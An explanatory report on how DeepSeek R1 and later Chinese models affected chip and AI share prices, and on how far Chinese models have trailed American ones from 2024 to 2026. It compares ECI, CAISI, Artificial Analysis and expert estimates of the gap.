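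Besides the competition from K3, investors were again worried about overspending on chips, according to analysts cited by Asia Times. Shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7% on 17 July, although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. But both Gordon and Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* point out that chip shares had been falling before K3 came out. Some of TSMC's loss would therefore probably have happened anyway.

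The comparison between Nvidia and other American companies is more reliable. Nvidia fell nearly twice as much as the chip index in January 2025, but in July 2026 it fell less than the index and less than Alphabet and Meta, whose models compete with Moonshot's. This supports Taboga's reading even if Zhipu and MiniMax are left out.

### Why Taboga does not claim that the models caused the losses

Measuring the effect of a release requires subtracting how shares would have moved without it, which Taboga did not do. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and the July period also included a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news can push prices up as well as down, so the true effect may have been larger than the observed fall. Taboga also picked the dates from market commentary and calls their exact boundaries "somewhat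 arbitrary". If commentators chose those days because prices fell, the figures are bound to show a fall.

Zhao's study, a preliminary working paper from Singapore Management University, does make the adjustment. It uses a standard model to predict each share's return from the movement of the whole market and from how small companies and cheaply valued companies perform relative to others. Zhao subtracted the predicted return from the actual return to get the "abnormal" return, then added up the abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. For companies that provide generative AI or the hardware for it, the total was −4.6%.

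This average fall is much smaller than Nvidia's 17% because it covers many companies and the period includes the quiet days before the fall and the partial recovery on the 28th. Counting from the release also avoids choosing the start date based on prices. The negative result therefore supports the view that R1 hurt the suppliers, though the method cannot separate R1's effect from that of other news that affected AI companies in particular.

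Zhao focused more on the companies that use AI. Those that had talked about generative AI in their earnings calls during 2023 and 2024 did 1.2% better than those that had not. Zhao puts the gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Further gains followed over the next month, and Zhao found no such effect in the days before the release. A general panic about technology would not have produced that difference, so investors apparently expected a free, capable model to help its users.

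R1 came out on the day of President Trump's inauguration (Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues, 2026), so politics could also have moved shares in the days that followed. To test for this, Zhao regrouped the companies by how often they had mentioned the presidential election and found no significant difference between the groups.

### What happened to demand for chips

The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were betting that it would sell fewer chips than they had expected. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. The company forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that this forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing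 chips to China.

The customers' accounts show the same growth. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, most of which now goes on AI. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of their total for 2024. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. In January 2026, a year after the DeepSeek scare, analysts had expected only about $475 billion.

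Nvidia's shares began to recover the day after the fall, and a year later they were 58% higher. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode a "massive overreaction". He competes with DeepSeek, but chip sales since then support his view. Selling may still have been reasonable at the time, because a share price reflects many possible futures. If investors suddenly saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much as they had thought, its shares would be expected to fall by about 17%, as they did.

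Some people predicted the outcome that same week. The asset manager Federated Hermes wrote that lower AI costs could help chipmakers in the long run. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. The effect depends on how much more people use AI when costs fall. If each answer needs a tenth of the computation, total demand for chips rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers.

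Taboga's figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, suggest a response on that scale. Weekly use grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. DeepSeek's price for output fell only about 2.5-fold between R1 and V4, although prices are a rough guide to computation. The closed models of the four leading American developers lost share to cheaper rivals, falling from 64% of the traffic to 23%, but their own use still grew 39-fold because total traffic grew so much. OpenRouter is only a small part of the wider market, and some of its growth must have come from customers who had previously bought elsewhere.

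These figures show that efficiency did not reduce demand for chips. The Jevons argument also requires that efficiency caused the increase, which the figures do not show. Models became more useful in those eighteen months. Reasoning models, and agents that carry out long tasks on their own, also use many more tokens per task. Nvidia's sales might therefore have grown almost as much without DeepSeek.

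Some companies base their plans on the Jevons argument. Meta expects to make Muse, its personal agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, yet it raised the lower end of its spending plans. Moonshot, by contrast, stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

It is unclear whether all this spending will pay off. Fitzgerald calculates that the four big American companies had $62 billion of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Chipmakers' customers have already paid for capacity that they still have to turn into profit.

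## How far behind were Chinese models before and after R1?

When R1 came out in January 2025, it was between one and four months behind the best American models on a broad index of AI ability. No earlier Chinese model had come so close, measured in months. The gap then widened, and most of the leading Chinese models of the next eighteen months were four to seven months behind when they were released. These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was anywhere from two to ten months behind, depending on the test.

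### How to measure a gap in months

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways of being behind. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking because they require only past test results, while a forward-looking gap remains a forecast until the follower catches up. If the leader makes a big jump today, the backward-looking gap stays the same because the follower still matches the same old model, but it now has further to go.

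Even a backward-looking gap rarely has one exact value, because a new Chinese model almost never scores the same as an earlier American one. An analyst can bracket the gap by finding the last leading American model that the Chinese model beat and the next one, which it failed to beat, and counting the months since each came out. Another method is to fit a curve to the leading American models' scores over time and find when it passed the Chinese model's score. The curve smooths out irregular release dates, but it can hide sudden jumps, and the result depends on the type of curve.

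The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. The follower's best score doesn't change between its releases, so the gap grows by a day every day until its next model comes out. Release-day figures are therefore low points, and an average over all days is higher.

All these methods need a single score for ability, although models take different tests of unequal difficulty. Researchers borrow a solution from school examinations, item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success, p, depends only on the difference:

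p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at two units above it is 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the observed results.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, applies this formula to individual tasks. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses overall scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. The slope is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. A model can get an ECI score without taking every benchmark.

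Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so the time it takes to gain one point fell from two months to less than one month.

### R1's position on the index

Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new test results come in, so scores from different dates should not be mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145.1 in the December 2025 data and 146.1 in the September 2026 data. The scores below come from the September 2026 release unless another date is given.

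R1 scored 139.7, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6), released 130 days earlier, and o1 (142.7), released 34 days earlier. R1 was therefore between 1.1 and 4.3 months behind. o1-preview does not narrow this range, because it came out on the same day as o1-mini and scored 135.8. If OpenAI's scores rose steadily between o1-mini and o1, they passed R1's score 2.7 months before R1's release. Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models gives a lag of 2.2 months.

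The scores are uncertain, but R1's place between o1-mini and o1 holds up well. Epoch AI's 90% interval for R1 runs from 137.3 to 140.8, entirely between the central scores of the other two models and just below o1's interval, which starts at 140.9. DeepSeek's own tests put R1 level with o1, but o1 was probably better across the wider range of tests in the index.

The table lists R1 and other Chinese models that set a national record on the index. The last column compares each with the best American model available on the day it came out.

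| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Months behind | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | At least 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 129.1 | 3.0–4.2 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4–6.2 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3–8.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 | 2.7 |
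| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6–6.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.2 |

V2 and R1 were the same number of points behind, but V2's gap in months was several times as long because American models had barely improved on the index in the year before V2. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best American model of April 2024 scored only 127.6. With so little improvement, a model three points below the leader looked more than a year behind. The large gap of early 2024 therefore reflects slow measured progress in the US as much as Chinese weakness.

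By the end of 2024, Chinese developers had nearly caught up in non-reasoning models. V3 scored between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from September 2024 and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October, which puts it two to three months behind American non-reasoning models. SemiAnalysis reached a similar result with a much simpler composite of four tests, on which V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5.

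But OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, and o1 was almost ten points ahead of V3. R1 cut the gap to three points in less than four weeks. This was the largest and fastest reduction in the table, and it came from matching one American advance soon after it happened.

DeepSeek did not keep up that pace. R1 remained the highest-scoring Chinese model until DeepSeek updated it on 28 May 2025. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.1, and the updated R1 still scored slightly below o1.

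The gap can now also be measured forward in the same data, from a US model's release until a Chinese model passed it. Chinese developers passed o1-mini after 4.3 months, with R1, and o1 after 7.2 months, with Qwen3 Thinking in July 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 in Epoch AI's December 2025 data, but Kimi K2.5 did so on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release. GPT-5 led Chinese models for 8.0 months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 6.0.

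Chinese developers took either 6.7 or 9.4 months to catch up with o3, depending on how strictly one defines catching up. The shorter figure follows the rule Epoch AI uses to measure the gap between the two countries, which counts models within one point of each other as equal. K2 Thinking scored 0.95 points less than o3 in November 2025. Either way, Chinese developers took longer to catch up with o3 than with o1-mini.

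### Other measurements from 2023 to 2026

In its best-known finding, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first equalled GPT-4 under the one-point rule.

Epoch AI's seven-month gap is longer than R1's gap on release day for two reasons. Epoch AI counts from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one equalled, which gives the upper end of the bracket. It also measures the gap every day, including during the long waits between Chinese releases. R1 was 4.3 months behind o1-mini on release, but by this method the gap had grown to 8.4 months just before R1's update in May 2025.

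Stanford's 2025 AI Index measures the gap in scores rather than months. It found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 13.5 to 31.6 percentage points on four well-known benchmarks at the end of 2023, but by only 0.3 to 8.1 points at the end of 2024, before R1. The index also used a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. There the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, shortly after R1's release. Part of the narrowing on the benchmarks was probably artificial, since leading models were approaching full marks on some of them.

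CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, was less favourable. CAISI compared R1, its May update and the August 2025 model V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest improvement over V3.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on four of the tests.

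| Test | R1 (Jan 2025) | V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

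In tests, R1 was nearly as good as GPT-5 at academic knowledge but far worse at repairing software and at hacking. These results show that R1's abilities were uneven, but not how far behind it was at its release, because GPT-5 came out more than six months later. DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly on problems with answers that software could check, while the software repair and hacking tests require a model to act as an agent, using tools over many steps.

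In a May 2026 report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, performed about as well as GPT-5, and so lagged the frontier by about eight months. It added that the American lead tended to be about that long.

Kimi K3 changed estimates of how far behind Chinese models were again in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), compared with 1.6 trillion for V4 Pro. The company tests models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, on which K3 ranked third in the world and scored between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Using release dates, scaling01 calculated a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. A line fitted to the index scores gave a gap of 2.9 months.

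Using K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5, scaling01 found a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later settled on a score of 157.3, but the range is unchanged because K3 still falls between the same two OpenAI models, from February and March 2026. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a similar gap of 5.1 months.

K3 was much further behind at hacking. British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked it to build working attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32%. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most dangerous stage, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

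The testers also asked K3 to break into a simulated company network, an attack of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have found a smaller difference.

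The newest figures are also mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and US models at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

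Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it had matched a closed American model within 93 days on a measure called the Progress Index. It was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In April, the best open-weight models had been six points behind on that index, according to Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). If Artificial Analysis kept the index's tests the same, the gap in points has roughly doubled since April, though the gap in months remains short.

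### Open against closed is a different comparison

Several of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Today that looks similar to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. The two comparisons overlapped much less before R1. In July 2024 the strongest open-weight model on the ECI was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, well ahead of any Chinese model.

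This helps explain why Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with its average of seven months for Chinese models. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI estimated the open models' gap at four months. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up if it might plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in both scores. The gap is six months if the open model must score strictly higher.

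China's best model is not always open. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus held the Chinese record on the ECI for a week in spring 2026, but customers could use it only through Alibaba's servers, so an index of open models would have left it out.

### Why the estimates differ

V4 Pro is the best case for comparing methods because so many people measured it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matched it on the Artificial Analysis index with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched it on narrow hacking tasks with models from August and November 2025, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders.

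| Basis | American models at a similar level | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose and reported | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| UK AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0–8.5 |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| ECI | Between o3-pro and GPT-5 | 8.5–10.4 |

One explanation is that developers can prepare for public tests. The questions may have been in the training data, or the developers may have tuned their models for that type of question. Private tests make this harder. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering benchmark, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private one built by CAISI, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

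*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern in 17 benchmarks. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so.

This evidence is suggestive, but private tests often also measure different skills from public ones. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite whole programs in another language, while SWE-Bench Verified tests whether it can fix faults in existing ones. V4 Pro could be worse at the first task even if nobody tuned it for the second. A better experiment would compare each model's scores on public and private questions of the same type.

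The choice of skills tested, and the weight each gets, can affect the measured gap as much as secrecy does. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers do well at both. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 covered agents or images and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. It was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

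CAISI's weighting favours the American models. It weights five fields equally, so its one hacking benchmark counts as much as its three mathematics benchmarks together. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on each mathematics benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's scores, but solved only 32% of the hacking tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI had to estimate the 32% from a sample of the tasks.

On CAISI's combined scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. One model's advantage over another varies by kind of task, which the scale doesn't account for. V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, although its combined score was 199 points lower.

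The ECI has the same weakness. It also relies on public results, which differ from model to model. In the December 2025 release, V3.1 scored slightly below the original R1, although it did better on seven of the eight tests that CAISI published for both. The ECI's uncertainty range for V3.1 is wide enough that either model could rank higher. Differences of a point or two between models are weak evidence, and at the current pace two points represent almost two months of progress.

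The evaluators have interests of their own. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek and Moonshot choose which results to advertise. CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running V4 Pro correctly.

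The ECI, which a private research group compiles mostly from other tests, puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro even further behind the frontier than CAISI's estimate of eight months. This is the strongest reason to trust CAISI's estimate. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but on the ECI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher and was only 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. China as a whole was probably closer to the frontier than CAISI's figure implies.

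American companies also withhold some models from the public, so a comparison of public models leaves these out. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model in April, but offered it only to selected organisations. scaling01 estimated that it would score about 161 on the ECI. Including it would hardly change K3's backward-looking gap, because OpenAI publicly released a model better than K3 within days of 24 February.

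It matters much more for the projected gap. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and expected a Chinese model to reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic's announcement, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. The trends of Moonshot and Zhipu alone pointed to the end of 2026. These forecasts used K3's preliminary score, which was almost two points too low, so the predicted dates may be slightly too late. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable scores for those.

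### Was January 2025 a turning point?

The strongest evidence for a turning point comes from the Artificial Analysis index. On yaroslavvb's chart, the gap between open and closed models peaked at 9.8 months with V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to 2–3.5 months by June 2026. However, the peak depends on matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. On the ECI, V3 scored 6.6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus and was at most 6.2 months behind the frontier. Without that peak, the decline on the chart would be much gentler.

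In other data, the gap narrowed at different times. On the AI Index's benchmarks, it narrowed mostly during 2024. In hacking, it narrowed well after R1. According to Clark, UK AISI found that open models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026. In the LessWrong post's data, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown somewhat since.

Whether Chinese models were catching up on the ECI depends on the starting point. From V3 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose 15.6 points a year, faster than the American trend of 14, so the gap narrowed. From R1 to K3, it rose only 11.9 points a year, so the gap widened. The two rates differ because R1, released less than four weeks after V3, was a single large jump.

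The clear break in the ECI data came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models and the rate of American progress more than doubled. Four months later, R1 became the first Chinese model to score above any of those models.

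## Did experts and officials change their estimates?

Many did, but the largest change in the table below came before R1. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI. In November, two months before R1, he said the United States was falling behind. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, changed his estimate much less. In September 2024 he said China was six to nine months behind, and in March 2025 he said it was about three months behind in some technologies. By the middle of 2026 people in Washington usually said China was six to eight months behind, which is close to Lee's estimate from before R1.

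| Date | Speaker | Stated gap | What the speaker compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee, head of 01.AI | Under 12 months | 01.AI and companies such as OpenAI |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | 2 years | AI development in general |
| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt, who runs a project on US rivalry with China | 2–3 years | AI in general |
| September 2024 | Lee | 6–9 months | The top language models |
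| October 2024 | Lee | 5 months | 01.AI and OpenAI |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | US falling behind | AI in general |
| Before R1 (public since July 2025) | OpenAI | 4–6 months | OpenAI and "competition" |
| January 2025, after R1 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 7–10 months | V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | Lee | 3 months, or ahead | Particular technologies |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "A matter of months" | Leading models |
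| May 2026 | Amodei | 6–12 months | The most dangerous hacking abilities |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | "A matter of weeks" | The best models |
| July 2026 | Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | 6–8 months | AI in general |

Some of the numbers in the third column are for language models, some for a single company and some only for hacking, so a difference between two of them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their estimate.

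### Estimates before R1

The high estimates of the American lead given in early 2024 were already out of date. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some experts put the lead at three years or more. Le reports in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'* that Tsai still put it at two years in April 2024 and said American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Alibaba. A month later, Fortune (2024) quoted Schmidt as saying that the US was "well ahead two or three years probably".

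On the ECI, the best Chinese model of May 2024 was about 14 months behind. If Tsai and Schmidt meant how long Chinese models would take to catch up with the best American model of the time, they were even further off, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 overtook the best American model of April 2024 within about five months.

Schmidt reversed his view at a Harvard forum on 18 November 2024. He had said at the same forum a year earlier that the US was leading. This time he said that China had subsidised its AI companies, had more electricity for training and appeared to have assembled enough chips, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview two days later, so that model cannot have changed his mind.

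Schmidt gave his reasons in a Bloomberg interview about his new book. A meeting had convinced him that China was two to two and a half years behind, but within a couple of weeks Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". In CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he names Alibaba's Qwen and "Hongyong", probably Tencent's Hunyuan. He said there that China had caught up or was very close behind, a weaker claim than the one he made at Harvard. Qwen2.5 was roughly five or six months behind on the ECI by mid-November, so Schmidt had first overstated the American lead and then denied that there was one.

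OpenAI's estimate proved more accurate. Katrina Mulligan, who according to The Washington Times (2025) works on the company's ties with the military, said OpenAI had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition. Chinese developers took four to seven months to pass OpenAI's first reasoning models on the ECI, which is close to that estimate. The Washington Times reports that the officials OpenAI briefed included members of the National Security Council, and that DeepSeek's progress then surprised many officials. They may have taken "competition" to mean other American companies.

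Lee's figures need more care because he was selling a model for much of this time. In March 2024 he believed that 01.AI had gone from eight years behind companies like OpenAI to less than one year behind in a single year, according to Fortune (2024). The eight-year figure means little, since 01.AI was less than a year old. In September he estimated that, across the industry, the top Chinese language models were six to nine months behind their U.S. counterparts and weaker ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*.

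The October figure came from the launch of 01.AI's model Yi-Lightning. Lee explained the calculation in TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). In blind votes by users, Yi-Lightning had just overtaken the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released five months earlier, in May. This is a proper way to measure a past gap, but it relies on one test and on a model that was no longer OpenAI's best. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September, and Lee said that many companies were now racing in that direction.

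In the same interview, Lee said he did not expect to shorten the gap, because American competitors were training on 100,000 chips and 01.AI on 2,000. He said that staying about six months behind would be a good result, and that doing better might require an unprecedented algorithm. Three months later, DeepSeek did better with a training method whose main ideas other laboratories could copy. Lee's forecast is good evidence that R1 surprised even people who had followed Chinese models closely and thought well of them.

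### After R1

Lee told Reuters in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind "in everything", but was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in others. His example of a Chinese lead was infrastructure software engineering, the work of getting the most out of the chips (Free Malaysia Today, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, 2025).

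The three-month estimate was slightly generous to China, because by the day of the interview R1 was two months old and 3.2 to 6.4 months behind on the ECI. Lee's business had also changed. In October he had promised that 01.AI would never give up pretraining, the expensive first stage of making a model. By March he was calling investment in proprietary models "courageous" for a start-up. 01.AI was turning to software that helps customers use such models, so a strong DeepSeek was less bad for him than before.

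Others reacted without giving a number. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Atalan, a data fellow there, wrote that the gap was "narrower than previously assumed". He pointed out that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models around the same time and said these could match o1. Hassabis played DeepSeek down in February 2025, saying it was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and seemed to have trained partly on the outputs of Western models, according to Fortune (2025).

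Lee is the only person in the table who gave figures in months both before and after R1, and his estimates don't represent those of a whole profession. Interviews are also a poor measure of expert opinion, because journalists choose whom to call and call more people after a surprise. If the average quoted estimate falls from two years to six months, the experts may have changed their minds, or reporters may have found different experts. Distinguishing the two would require asking the same panel the same question, with "gap" defined, in December 2024 and again in February 2025. Individual forecasts are hard to score when the speaker doesn't say which models and tests would count.

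### The return to six to eight months

Statements over the following year conflicted. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". According to *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025), he blamed Western cynicism and export restrictions, among other things. Nvidia loses sales because of those restrictions. Schmidt changed his view again in December 2025, warning at another Harvard event that a lack of funding might make China fall behind, as reported in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* (Chang).

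In January 2026, Hassabis put the gap at a "matter of months". He said Chinese models were closer than many people had believed a year or two earlier, according to investingLive (2026). His remark was as much about other people's opinions as about the models. By the broad measurements, the gap had been a matter of months since late 2024.

Estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI began to converge in 2026. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, describing a general view that China had been about seven months behind. The newsletter Interconnects described a debate between estimates of six and nine months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) gave a range of six to twelve months and said American policymakers took comfort in it.

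This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most commentators were probably repeating Epoch AI's average of seven months or CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro rather than making their own estimates.

### The claim that China had caught up

A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. A day after the release, Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was gone. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called K3 "concerning" and said that it scored "at or near the frontier" on some tests. He concluded that America should regulate AI less, as he had argued for years, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*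 (2026).

Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies Chinese AI at the American Enterprise Institute, made the most specific version of the claim. In his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", he wrote that the gap, conventionally put at six to eight months, had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Fedasiuk was right on one well-known index, Artificial Analysis, where scaling01's comparison of release dates put K3 only five to seven weeks behind. On the ECI, K3 trailed by about five months. Fedasiuk's figure fairly describes K3 at the everyday programming and office tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index, but the title of his report covers much more than those tasks.

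Chris McGuire replied at the end of July in an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He said that China was still six to eight months behind and cited a joint American and British assessment that K3 was about six months behind in hacking. He thought China was holding its position but depended on American chips and on copying American models to do so. McGuire wants Washington to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, and his account of the gap, in which the US has a real lead that it could widen, supports that policy.

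Several other estimates fell between the two. Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, which overlaps with the ECI result. An opinion piece summarised by OODAloop described K3 as a good model that was below the frontier and probably lacked dangerous hacking skills. scaling01 argued that K3 looked so close partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their newest models, and that nobody would have talked about catching up if those models had been available. scaling01 also thought that careful safety testing before release might hide another month of the American lead.

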